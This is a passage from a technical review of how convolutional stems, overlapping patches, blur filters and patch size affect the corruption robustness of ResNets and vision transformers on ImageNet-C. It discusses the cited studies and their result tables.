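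The Robust-ResNets also did poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. They classified 11.8% to 14.0% correctly, compared with 19.9% for DeiT-S and 7.0% for ResNet-50. With larger, 320-pixel input images, the gap to DeiT-S narrowed to between 1.3 and 4.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suspect that objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual. Small objects would be harder to recognize with a stem that discards fine detail, but DeiT-S uses the same 16-pixel patches and does better.

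### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the stem swap in ResNets on ImageNet-C since Wang and colleagues presented their results at ICLR 2023. The closest follow-up concerns their other claim, about kernel size. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels of up to 31×31. RepLKNet had an mCE of 36.5, compared with 45.5 for a large ViT with 16-pixel patches and 58.3 for BiT, a ResNet-style network with small kernels. All three networks were trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of photographs, before training on ImageNet. The results support Wang and colleagues' view that a network without attention can match a transformer on corrupted images. But the networks differ in stem, kernels and training, so the figures neither confirm nor refute the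 gain from P16.

Other studies have swapped stems in a ResNet-50 but measured robustness to adversarial attacks rather than corruption error. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) found that a patchify stem improved robustness to one kind of attack but not to another. In *Robust Principles* (2023), a 4×4 patchify stem made the network more robust than the original stem did, but less robust than a convolutional stem did.

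## Small convolutions in place of the patch layer in vision transformers

A stack of 3×3 convolutions in a ResNet kept clean accuracy high but barely reduced corruption error. Researchers have run the opposite test on vision transformers, replacing the usual 16×16 patch layer with small convolutions. At equal FLOPs, the swap raises clean accuracy by about one to three points. Corruption error probably falls too, but results so far suggest it falls no further than expected from the gain in clean accuracy.

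### Clean accuracy with one transformer block removed

Xiao and colleagues built four pairs of vision transformers, with about 1, 4, 18 and 36 billion FLOPs. The two models in each pair have the same token length and number of attention heads. One has a patch layer with p = 16, and the other has a convolutional stem and one fewer transformer block.

The stem grows with the model. The 4-billion model uses the four-layer stack with 48 to 384 channels, and the smallest model uses the same design at half the width. The 18-billion model has six 3×3 layers, four of them with stride 2, with 64, 128, 128, 256, 256 and 512 channels. The 36-billion model reuses this six-layer stem, because a stem that used as much compute as one of its transformer blocks would have been unreasonably large. The model still has one fewer block than the matching patch-stem model, so it uses slightly less compute.

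The table gives clean accuracy in percent after 400 epochs on ImageNet. The last column gives the convolutional stem's gain when the models were first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K.

| FLOPs, patch / convolutional (billions) | Patch layer | Convolutional stem | Gain | Gain with ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 / 1.1 | 72.3 | 75.3 | 3.0 | not tested |
| 3.9 / 4.0 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
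| 17.5 / 17.7 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 35.9 / 35.0 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Xiao and colleagues summarise the gain as about one to two points, which fits all but the smallest model. Extra compute cannot explain it, since the two models in each pair differ by less than 3% in FLOPs and the one with convolutions has fewer weights. More convolution does not necessarily help. In the original ViT study, a hybrid whose stem was most of a ResNet-50 (40 convolutional layers) did no better than the ordinary ViT.

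Part of the gain comes from faster learning. For the 4-billion pair, the convolutional stem's lead shrinks from 2.4 points after 100 epochs to 1.6 after 200 and 1.0 after 400. The measured difference between stems therefore depends on when training stops, and any difference in corruption error would too.

### Steadier training

The paper is mainly about how easily the models train. Xiao and colleagues compared two optimisers: AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the usual choice for convolutional networks. With the patch layer, switching from AdamW to SGD lowered accuracy by up to 10 points, and many long runs failed altogether. With the convolutional stem, the difference was much smaller, and it was under 0.2 points for the larger models on long training schedules.

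Each model was also trained with 64 random pairs of learning rate (the size of each update) and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), for 50 epochs each time. With SGD, about 60% of the 18-billion-flop models with convolutions finished within four points of the best result, compared with fewer than 20% of those with patch layers. Most of the other patch-layer models never converged. The difference was smaller with AdamW.

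The advantage persists in much deeper networks. In a 48-block transformer, the stem accounts for only about 2% of the compute, yet replacing it clearly improved accuracy and stability. At 72 billion FLOPs, training error spiked at random, so the researchers lowered the weight decay, copied the stem from the 36-billion-FLOP model and froze it. With these changes, the convolutional stem outperformed the patch stem by 0.6 points after pretraining on ImageNet-21K.

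A shared training recipe can therefore also bias a comparison of corruption error between stems, since a badly trained patch model would make more errors on both clean and corrupted images.

### Stems between a patch layer and a stack of convolutions

Xiao and colleagues designed four intermediate stems, S1 to S4, to see which part of the patch layer causes problems. Each applies three 3×3 convolutions, then a patch layer that cuts the resulting grid of features into non-overlapping squares. The squares are 2×2 in S1, 4×4 in S2, 8×8 in S3 and 16×16 in S4. The convolutions shrink the image less as the squares get bigger, and not at all in S4, so the final grid is always 14×14.

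The table shows clean error after 50 epochs for models of about 4 billion FLOPs, with learning rate and weight decay tuned for each stem.

| Stem | Square size in the patch layer | Stem FLOPs (millions) | Error with AdamW | Error with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | none | 435 | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| S1 | 2×2 | 422 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| S2 | 4×4 | 422 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
| S3 | 8×8 | 458 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
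| S4 | 16×16 | 407 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Patch layer alone | 16×16 | 58 | 27.7 | 33.0 |

Error rises steadily with the size of the squares, and so does the extra error from using SGD instead of AdamW. S4's error is still lower than the plain patch layer's, by 1.5 points with AdamW and 5.1 with SGD, so a few narrow convolutions help even when a 16×16 patch layer follows them. The full convolutional stem's error is another 2.2 points lower because it shrinks the image in small steps. These gaps would be smaller after 400 epochs.

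The series would be well suited to a test on corrupted images, because patch size varies from 2 to 16 while the final grid and the compute of S1 to S4 hardly change. In the ResNets, large patches raised clean error and lowered corruption error. Large patches raise clean error in this series too, and it would be useful to know whether they also lower corruption error on ImageNet-C.

### Why convolutions ease optimisation

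Xiao and colleagues conjecture that the patch layer's large window and large stride, which are unusual in convolutional networks, are to blame. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), an Alibaba group unconnected with the ResNet experiments, found in *Scaled ReLU Matters for Training Vision Transformers* that the convolutions do little without the nonlinear steps between them.

One group of researchers used a stem with three convolutions (7×7 with stride 2, then two 3×3 with stride 1) before an 8×8 patch layer. Each convolution is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, and a ReLU. They removed these parts one at a time from a DeiT-S with this stem and trained each version with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, twice the baseline's.

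| First layers | Warm-up epochs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patch layer | 5 | training failed |
| Patch layer | 20 | 80.0 |
| Patch layer, normalisation, ReLU | 5 | 79.8 |
| Convolutions, no normalisation or ReLU | 5 | training failed |
| Convolutions, no normalisation or ReLU | 20 | 80.0 |
| Convolutions with normalisation only | 5 | training failed |
| Convolutions with ReLU only | 5 | 81.5 |
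| Convolutions with both | 5 | 81.9 |

Stacked convolutions with no nonlinearity between them are equivalent to a single wider convolution. In this stem, that is a linear layer with a 29×29 window and a stride of 16 pixels, so neighbouring tokens share pixels. It reached 80.0%, the same as the plain patch layer with the same warm-up, so overlap alone did not improve accuracy on clean images.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2021) provide independent support in *Incorporating Convolution Designs into Visual Transformers*, although they draw a different conclusion from it. They built CeiT, a transformer whose stem is a narrow version of ResNet's, with a 7×7 convolution (stride 2, 32 channels), batch normalisation and a max pool. A 4×4 patch layer then turns the 56×56 grid into the usual 196 tokens. Adding this stem to DeiT-Ti, the tiny version of DeiT, raised clean accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%.

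Three simpler versions lowered accuracy, by 0.8 points for a single 7×7 convolution with stride 4, 1.1 for a 5×5 convolution, and 1.8 for two 3×3 convolutions with stride 2. The last result seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues, whose stem is also a stack of 3×3 convolutions with stride 2. But Yuan and colleagues list no activation in their stems, so these three were probably linear, while the max pool made the successful versions nonlinear.

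The Alibaba results and those of Xiao and colleagues conflict over stride. Xiao and colleagues found that four steps of stride 2 beat strides of 2, 1, 1 and 8, the arrangement in S3. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found the reverse: strides of 2, 2, 2 and 2 gave 81.0%, while strides of 2, 1, 1 and 8 gave 81.9%.

Compute may explain much of this. The Alibaba group took its stem from another transformer, VOLO, and kept all 12 transformer blocks. With VOLO's 64 channels, strides of 2, 1, 1 and 8 would need about 1.35 billion multiply-adds, compared with roughly 0.57 billion for four stride-2 steps and 0.06 billion for the patch layer. Xiao and colleagues kept the compute of their stems nearly constant, so their ranking is the better guide. The Alibaba gain of 2.1 points over the baseline DeiT-S is probably also inflated, since the larger stem would add more than a quarter to the model's FLOPs.

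The Alibaba group also offers a theory. It treats normalisation followed by ReLU as one function with a learned shift α and a learned scale β for each channel:

$$\text{ReLU}_{\alpha,\beta}(x) = \beta \max(x + \alpha, 0)$$

The first attention layer multiplies each channel by learned weights. Write a for the combined size of the channel's shift and scale, √(α² + β²), and w for the size of its attention weights. Multiplying a by some number η and dividing w by the same η leaves the output unchanged, so training is free to choose the η that makes weight decay cheapest. The cost is

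$$\eta^2 a^2 + \frac{w^2}{\eta^2} \ge 2aw$$

and the best η reaches the lower bound. Weight decay therefore acts as a penalty proportional to w itself, which is heavier for channels with a large scale. The group argues that this restrains updates where they could do most damage. The proof freezes every other parameter in the network, so it describes a plausible mechanism and does not show that this mechanism prevents the failures. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

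The group also measured how similar the tokens were to one another in each layer. The full convolutional stem made them more varied in the early layers than the patch layer did, which may help attention. The Alibaba team found that a ReLU after the patch layer allowed the higher learning rate, but Xiao and colleagues found that normalisation and a ReLU there did not improve stability.

### From clean accuracy to corruption error

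Xiao and colleagues report no results on ImageNet-C or any other set of corrupted images. When they call the convolutional stem more robust, they mean that it tolerates different training settings. The Alibaba paper's main experiments do not include corrupted images either.

The only shifted test set in Xiao and colleagues' paper is ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of ordinary photographs that its makers gathered by the original ImageNet procedure. Errors on the two sets follow a straight line almost perfectly (correlation 0.99):

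$$\text{V2 error} = 1.31 \times \text{clean error} + 5.0$$

Transformers with patch layers, transformers with convolutional stems and convolutional networks all lie close to the same line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on new photographs. The convolutional stem therefore improves accuracy on new photographs by about as much as its gain in clean accuracy predicts. New photographs are a much milder test than noise or blur, so this is only weak evidence about the stem's effect on corruption error.

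In their paper on robust transformers, Mao and colleagues report ImageNet-C mCEs of 71.1, 54.6 and 48.5 for the tiny, small and base DeiT models, whose clean accuracies are 72.2%, 79.9% and 81.8%. For each point of clean accuracy gained, mCE falls by about 2.1 points between the tiny and small models and about 3.2 points between the small and base models. If the stem of Xiao and colleagues adds one point of clean accuracy to a 4-billion-FLOP model, mCE should fall by roughly three points even if the stem has no particular benefit on corrupted images, so only a larger fall would indicate effective robustness.

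### The convolutional embedding in RVT

Mao and colleagues tested this idea in a study of robustness. They changed one component of DeiT-Ti at a time and combined the changes that helped into a new model, the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT). For the patch embedding, they tried alternatives including the convolutional stem from CeiT, which they adopted.

The main comparison of embeddings uses clean accuracy and accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction most increases the network's error. FGSM is a poor stand-in for image corruption, because a stem could make the attacker's calculation harder without making blurred photographs easier to classify.

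The full RVT models, which Mao and colleagues mark with an asterisk, do have ImageNet-C scores, shown below. The last column is the mCE expected of a DeiT with the same clean accuracy, based on a straight line between neighbouring DeiT models. For the last two RVTs, the line is extended slightly beyond the base DeiT.

| Model | FLOPs (billions) | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE predicted from DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
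| DeiT-Ti | 1.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | |
| RVT-Ti* | 1.3 | 79.2 | 57.0 | 56.1 |
| DeiT-S | 4.6 | 79.9 | 54.6 | |
| RVT-S* | 4.7 | 81.9 | 49.4 | 48.2 |
| DeiT-B | 17.6 | 81.8 | 48.5 | |
| RVT-B* | 17.7 | 82.7 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

At equal compute, RVT has a lower mCE than DeiT, by 14.1 points at the tiny size, 5.2 at the small size and 1.7 at the base size. Its clean accuracy is also higher, by 7.0, 2.0 and 0.9 points, and this accounts for the whole improvement in mCE. All three RVTs have an mCE about one point higher than the line fitted to the DeiT models predicts from their clean accuracy. A direct comparison supports this, since RVT-S* and DeiT-B have almost the same clean accuracy and DeiT-B has the slightly lower mCE, though it uses nearly four times the compute.

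DeiT-S did better on ImageNet-C than an ordinary ResNet of the same clean accuracy, and RVT has a similar advantage but not a larger one. For a fixed compute budget, RVT is still the better model.

The convolutional embedding can account for only part of these totals, because RVT also adds a depthwise convolution inside each block, replaces the class token with an average over all tokens and uses more attention heads. The asterisked versions add a new way of scaling attention by position and patch-wise augmentation, which distorts individual patches of the training images. These two changes contributed little at the small size. Without them, RVT-S has a clean accuracy of 81.7% and an mCE of 50.1.

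Yuan and colleagues tested the parts of CeiT separately on DeiT-Ti, which gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. The stem added 1.2 points of clean accuracy, a depthwise convolution inside the blocks added 2.1, and a change to how the network combines class tokens from different layers added 0.6. The stem needs about 78 million multiply-adds in DeiT-Ti, against 29 million for the patch layer, so using it increases the model's total by only about 4%.

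If the stem worked only through clean accuracy, its 1.2-point gain at the tiny size would lower mCE by an estimated 2.6 points or so, based on the DeiT line. This is less than a fifth of RVT-Ti*'s improvement. A stem with a separate benefit would have to lower DeiT-Ti's mCE by clearly more than 2.6 points. RVT's totals show no sign of such a benefit, but they can't exclude one, because another change might have hidden it by raising clean accuracy without helping as much on corrupted images.

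The best-supported explanation for why the convolutional stem helps transformers on corrupted images is that it makes the network a better classifier in general. The small effect of the convolutional stem in ResNets is also consistent with this explanation.

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a later ImageNet-C comparison of transformers that differ only in their stem. Later work on the stem of Xiao and colleagues has studied adversarial attacks instead. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), the stem improved a small ViT on every measure and increased its FLOPs by 8.1%.

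## Overlapping patches and blur filters before downsampling

A convolutional stem changes several things at once, so its results cannot show what overlapping windows do on their own. Widening a patch layer's window while keeping the same stride tests overlap separately. Researchers have tried this on two small transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-S, and others have added fixed blur filters to ResNet-50, which also makes neighbouring samples share pixels. Both changes lower error on corrupted images. The gain in clean accuracy accounts for much of the drop in DeiT-S and ResNet-50, but the drop in Swin-T is larger than that gain predicts.

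### A stripe pattern sampled every four pixels

For example, a row of pixels might have stripes that repeat every five pixels, with two bright pixels of value 100 followed by three dark pixels of value 0. A layer with stride 4 starts its windows at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, after which the outputs repeat. The table shows the five outputs for four different windows.

| Window | Outputs |
|---|---|
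| One pixel | 100, 0, 0, 0, 100 |
| Average of 4 pixels | 50, 50, 50, 25, 25 |
| Average of 5 pixels | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| 5 pixels with weights 1, 1, −1, −1, 0 | 200, 0, −200, −100, 100 |

The single-pixel window produces broad bands, two bright samples and then three dark ones, that repeat every 20 pixels. The image contains no such bands. They are an alias of the fine stripes, and their period follows from the stripe period and the stride:

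$$\frac{1}{\left|\frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{4}\right|} = 20 \text{ pixels}$$

Samples taken s pixels apart can represent only patterns that repeat every 2s pixels or more (the Nyquist limit). Finer patterns reappear as coarser ones. For a patch layer with p = 16, the limit is 32 pixels, and most of the fine detail in a photograph falls below it.

Averaging before sampling weakens the false bands. A 4×4 patch layer with equal weights reduces their brightness swing from 100 to 25. A five-pixel window covers exactly one stripe period, so every output equals the stripes' average brightness and the bands disappear. The window width that removes the bands depends on the stripe period, but a wider window can generally suppress more of the patterns that are too fine for the stride to represent.

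A trained layer does not have to use its window this way. The last row of the table has the same five-pixel window with the weights of a simple edge detector, and its outputs vary more than those of the single pixel. Smoothing also removes detail that can help classification. The patch layer of a ViT-B/16 maps the 768 numbers in a patch to 768 outputs, so its channels can together keep everything in the patch, even though each channel alone may be aliased.

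The training objective does not directly favor smooth filters, so Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, tested whether a network learns them anyway. He added blur filters to VGG, an older convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With fixed blur filters three and five pixels wide, the network gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 98.0% and 98.4% of the time. When the filters started with the same weights but could change during training, accuracy held but agreement fell to 97.5% and 97.3%.

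### Wider patch windows in DeiT-S and Swin-T

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions*, widened the patch window by k pixels on every side, from p×p to (p+2k)×(p+2k). They kept the stride at p and filled the places where the window reaches past the image edge with zeros, so the number of tokens does not change. They trained the models for 300 epochs with a recipe close to DeiT's.

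The same k widens the window proportionally much more in Swin-T, whose patches are only 4 pixels wide. At k = 4, the window is 1.5 times its original width in DeiT-S and three times its original width in Swin-T.

Tian and colleagues don't report FLOPs, so the fourth column below gives the added compute, calculated from the window size, in millions of multiply-adds. The last column gives the mCE predicted from clean accuracy by a straight line. For DeiT-S, the line runs through neighbouring DeiT sizes. For Swin-T, it runs through Swin-T and the next larger Swin.

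| Model | k | Window | Added FLOPs (millions) | Clean accuracy | mCE | Predicted mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 0 | 16×16 | 0 | 79.83 | 54.60 | |
| DeiT-S | 1 | 18×18 | 15 | 80.45 | 52.40 | 52.7 |
| DeiT-S | 2 | 20×20 | 33 | 80.40 | 53.10 | 52.8 |
| DeiT-S | 4 | 24×24 | 72 | 79.77 | 52.94 | 54.7 |
| Swin-T | 0 | 4×4 | 0 | 81.16 | 61.96 | |
| Swin-T | 1 | 6×6 | 18 | 81.61 | 57.74 | 60.4 |
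| Swin-T | 2 | 8×8 | 43 | 81.59 | 57.54 | 60.5 |
| Swin-T | 4 | 12×12 | 116 | 81.52 | 56.11 | 60.7 |

Compute is not an issue here. Even the widest windows add less than 3% to models of about 4.5 billion FLOPs.

DeiT-S's mCE fell by 1.5 to 2.2 points. At k = 1 and k = 2, clean accuracy also rose by about 0.6 points, which is enough to explain the improvement. At k = 4, clean accuracy was unchanged but mCE was still 1.7 points lower, so some of that improvement may come from overlap itself. In Swin-T, mCE was lower than predicted with all three windows, by 2.6 points at k = 1 and 4.6 at k = 4. Swin-T with the widest window still has a higher mCE than the unmodified DeiT-S, despite its better clean accuracy.

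The baselines weaken this evidence. For both models, the scores at k = 0 are identical to those Tian and colleagues list for the publicly released weights, so they may have compared their own training runs with runs by other groups. Swin-T's original recipe differs from DeiT's, and a difference in recipe would lower mCE for every modified Swin-T.

The result of their other architectural change fits that suspicion. Adding a depthwise convolution to the small network inside each transformer block lowered the mCE of Swin-T by 6.7 points, close to the 5.9 points from the widest patch window. The two changes together lowered it by 7.9 points, far less than the sum of their separate gains. Either the two designs fix the same weakness, or part of each gain comes from something they share, such as the training recipe. The comparison between k = 4 and k = 1 does not depend on the baseline, and it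 showed a 1.6-point lower mCE for the wider window, with slightly lower clean accuracy.

### Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression

Tian and colleagues also break the DeiT-S results down by corruption type. The table gives the change in corruption error, so negative numbers are improvements. The noise, blur and weather rows are averages over the corruption types in each group.

| Corruption | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
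|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | −2.9 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| Blur (4 types) | −1.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Weather (4 types) | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Contrast | −1.9 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| JPEG compression | −4.4 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Pixelation | −7.0 | −6.3 | −6.4 |
| Elastic stretching | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Pixelation improved most by far, followed by JPEG compression and the three types of noise. At k = 1, these five corruption types supply about 60% of the total gain. All five add fine detail that was not in the photograph, such as specks or block edges, which a window that smooths before sampling should suppress. Blur removes fine detail, leaving less to alias, and the gains on blurred images are small.

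Another possible reason is that JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8×8 pixels, so every edge between 16×16 patches in a 224×224 image is also an edge between blocks. A non-overlapping patch layer never has pixels from both sides of a patch edge in one window, while an 18×18 window does. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it could not account for the gain on noise.

### Shuffled tiles and the patch grid

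A ViT depends on where its patch edges fall. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cut test photographs into square tiles and shuffled them at random, which usually makes the picture unrecognisable to a person. They then gave the shuffled images to a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet.

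The ViT classified 84.1% of the intact images correctly. With shuffled tiles of 32 pixels, its accuracy was 57.8%, while a comparable convolutional network classified only 9.2% of shuffled images correctly. With tiles of 24 pixels, the ViT's accuracy fell to 32.9%.

Shuffling 32-pixel tiles changes only the positions of the patches, because each tile holds four whole patches. Tiles of 24 pixels do not line up with the patch grid, so one patch in three along each side of the image straddles a seam, and about 56% of all patches contain pieces of two or more unrelated tiles. Qin and colleagues suggest that non-overlapping patches partly explain the model's tolerance of shuffling, since it can recognise many objects from separate patches regardless of their arrangement.

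The comparison is flawed because the 24-pixel tiles are smaller as well as misaligned. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 384×384 images, which contain 144 tiles of 32 pixels but 256 tiles of 24 pixels. Some of the fall from 57.8% to 32.9% must therefore come from the finer scrambling. Tiles of 40 pixels would have separated the two effects better, since they are larger than 32 pixels and still misaligned. Qin and colleagues also approximated overlapping patches with misaligned tiles instead of training a ViT with overlapping patches.

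Shuffling is not one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the link to corruption error is indirect. Qin and colleagues tested for a link by training a ViT-B/16 not to make confident predictions on an image after they randomly rotated each of its patches, which discourages the model from relying on isolated patches. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 52.4% on ImageNet-C and from 77.6% to 78.2% on clean images. Between DeiT-S and DeiT-B, ImageNet-C accuracy rises by about 2.5 points for each point of clean accuracy, which would predict a gain of 1.5 points here. The measured gain is 1.6 points, so this result is little evidence that patch-bound features cause extra errors on corrupted images.

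### Fixed blur filters in ResNet-50

Blur filters offer a more direct test of aliasing because their weights are fixed and smooth. Zhang's method runs every downsampling layer with stride 1, then shrinks the result with a fixed blur filter of stride 2. Max pooling shows why the blur comes before the sampling. On the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, a max pool with a window of two and stride 2 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. When the row moves by one pixel, the same pool gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur between the maximum and the sampling, the original row gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the shifted row gives 0.75 at every position, so the two outputs are much closer.

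Zhang trained ResNet-50 with three filters of increasing width. The widest has weights in the ratio 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 in each direction.

| Filter width | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 76.16 | 76.4 |
| 2 | 76.81 | 75.2 |
| 3 | 76.83 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 77.04 | 73.4 |

Clean accuracy and corruption error both improved, which Zhang had not expected because blurring removes information. The largest improvements were on nearly the same corruption types as with overlapping patches. With the widest filter, plain error fell by 4.2 to 4.7 points on the three noise types, 4.4 on pixelation and 3.5 on JPEG compression, but it did not improve on motion blur or elastic stretching.

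The blurred network also uses more compute. In the common PyTorch version of ResNet-50, 3×3 convolutions do the downsampling at the start of stages 2, 3 and 4. Running them at stride 1 adds about 1.0 billion multiply-adds to the original 4.1 billion, so Zhang's comparison does not hold compute equal. He did not add a blur to the first convolution, the 7×7 layer at the start of the stem, because that would also have increased compute.

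Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, argue that blur filters should be used only where a network cannot learn to smooth. A convolution with a 1×1 window covers one position at a time, so it cannot smooth, whatever its weights. ResNet-50 has such layers with stride 2 in its shortcut connections, which carry a copy of the signal around a block. These layers skip three quarters of the positions on the grid, like the one-pixel window in the stripe example. A 7×7 convolution is large enough to learn a smoothing filter.

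They tested this by adding blur at one place at a time, trying several filter widths and positions relative to the layer, and averaging three training runs per setting. Without blur, clean accuracy was 76.49%.

| Place of the blur | Best clean accuracy | Worst clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 7×7 convolution | 76.18 | 74.63 |
| Max pool in the stem | 76.56 | 74.60 |
| Strided convolutions inside blocks | 76.88 | 76.61 |
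| Strided 1×1 shortcuts | 77.15 | 76.62 |

Every blur setting lowered clean accuracy at the first convolution and raised it at the shortcuts. Blurring everywhere except the first convolution gave 77.47%. These results support the idea that a wide stem window needs no added blur, but they do not show that the trained 7×7 layer smooths its input. The layer may instead depend on detail that a blur removes.

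### Blur gains at equal clean accuracy

Vasconcelos and colleagues report an mCE of 70.0 for their blurred ResNet-50 and compare it with the published 76.7 for the ordinary network. Most of that gap does not come from blur, because their own ResNet-50 without blur, trained for 180 epochs, has an mCE of 71.2. The blurred network's mCE is 1.2 points lower than that, with nearly equal clean accuracy and half as many epochs of training.

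The table below pairs networks with and without blur from both papers. RandAugment distorts the training images, and Swish is a smooth replacement for ReLU. The last column gives the fall in mCE predicted from the rise in clean accuracy. Its lower figure uses 1.3 points of mCE per point of clean accuracy, the rate between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results. Its higher figure uses about 3.1 points, the rate among the deeper ResNets of Bai and colleagues.

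| Network | Clean accuracy, without and with blur | mCE, without and with blur | Fall in mCE | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 76.2, 77.0 | 76.4, 73.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 77.4, 77.5 | 71.2, 70.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| The same with RandAugment | 77.2, 78.4 | 67.4, 65.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 to 3.7 |
| The same with RandAugment and Swish | 78.1, 78.8 | 66.9, 64.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 to 2.2 |

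Blur lowered mCE in all four pairs, but clean accuracy also rose each time. In the first two pairs, mCE was 0.3 to 1.9 points lower than both predictions, and in the last two it was within the predicted range. A blur filter may therefore lower a ResNet-50's mCE by one or two points more than better clean accuracy explains, though the extra gain could be almost zero when the training images are heavily distorted. RandAugment seems to provide some of the same benefit as blur. In the RandAugment pair, blur changed the corruption errors for the three noise types by no more than one point, whereas in Zhang's network noise was among the corruptions that improved most.

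None of these ImageNet-C figures comes from a blur at the first convolution, so the closest available test is a blur at the max pool, the second half of the ResNet stem. In networks with blurred shortcuts and RandAugment, adding this blur lowered mCE from 66.2 to 65.2 and raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points. When the networks also used Swish, adding it changed mCE from 65.1 to 65.3 and left clean accuracy unchanged. One gain and one null result are too little evidence to credit the stem with any of the improvement.

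Blur also cannot remove all aliasing from a network with nonlinear steps. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, note that blurring before sampling is enough in a linear system, but a nonlinearity can create new fine patterns afterwards. A ReLU, for instance, puts a sharp corner into a smooth wave. They found that on images unlike the training photographs, networks with Zhang's filters still changed their prediction up to 20% of the time after a one-pixel shift.

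### Smoothing between tokens in transformers

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer*, attribute aliasing in a ViT to the patch layer, which cuts the image into separate squares, and to self-attention, which then resamples the features from that limited set of tokens. They built a small module that smooths the token grid with a content-dependent mixture of eight fixed filters and then normalises the result. They placed it at different points in DeiT-S and Swin-T and measured clean accuracy.

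| Position of the module | DeiT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| After the patch layer | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| After attention | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| After attention and its shortcut | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The module adds only about 0.1 billion FLOPs to Swin-T. Smoothing the attention output raised clean accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Smoothing directly after the patch layer lowered it slightly, as a blur at the first convolution did in ResNet-50.

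A filter after the patch layer can't prevent that layer's aliasing, because the layer has already sampled the image every 16 or 4 pixels. In the stripe example, the false 20-pixel bands would already be in the tokens, and averaging neighbouring tokens would blur them along with any real pattern of the same width. Widening the patch window, as Tian and colleagues did, allows smoothing before sampling, which may be why it raised clean accuracy in most of their models while a filter after the patch layer lowered it.

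Qian and colleagues also claim better robustness for their module. Their comparison of positions measures only clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a filter after the patch layer would lower corruption error while losing 0.2 or 0.3 points on clean images. In the ResNets, 16×16 patches lowered corruption error but lost more clean accuracy.

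## Patch size in vision transformers as pretraining data grows

Most of the networks compared so far learned from ImageNet alone. Large ViTs usually train first on a much bigger collection of photographs (pretraining) and then briefly on ImageNet (fine-tuning). The amount of pretraining data affects how much a smaller patch helps. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-C in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021). In all six of their pairs of ViTs that differ in patch size, the model with 16-pixel patches classifies more corrupted images correctly than the one with 32-pixel patches. However, it needs about four times the compute, and it improves less on corrupted images than its gain in clean accuracy would predict.

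### Five ViTs and three pretraining sets

For these tests, Bhojanapalli and colleagues used ViTs and ResNets already trained by the groups that built them. The ViTs come in base (86 million parameters), large (307 million) and huge (632 million) sizes. The base and large models use patches of 32 or 16 pixels, and the huge model uses 14-pixel patches.

The models differ in their pretraining data:

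- ILSVRC-2012, the standard ImageNet training set, with about 1.3 million images
- ImageNet-21k, with about 12.8 million images
- JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images with about 375 million labels

All the models finish their training on ILSVRC-2012. Most take 384×384 images, which become 144 tokens at patch size 32 and 576 tokens at patch size 16.

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ImageNet-C accuracy, in percent. The ImageNet-C figure is plain accuracy averaged over 19 corruption types, including the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning.

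| Model | ILSVRC-2012 | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 73.4 / 48.8 | 81.3 / 62.8 | 80.7 / 62.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.9 / 52.2 | 84.0 / 65.8 | 84.1 / 67.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 71.2 / 47.7 | 81.0 / 65.1 | 84.4 / 70.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.5 / 49.3 | 85.1 / 70.0 | 87.1 / 76.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | no model | 85.1 / 71.1 | 88.3 / 78.7 |

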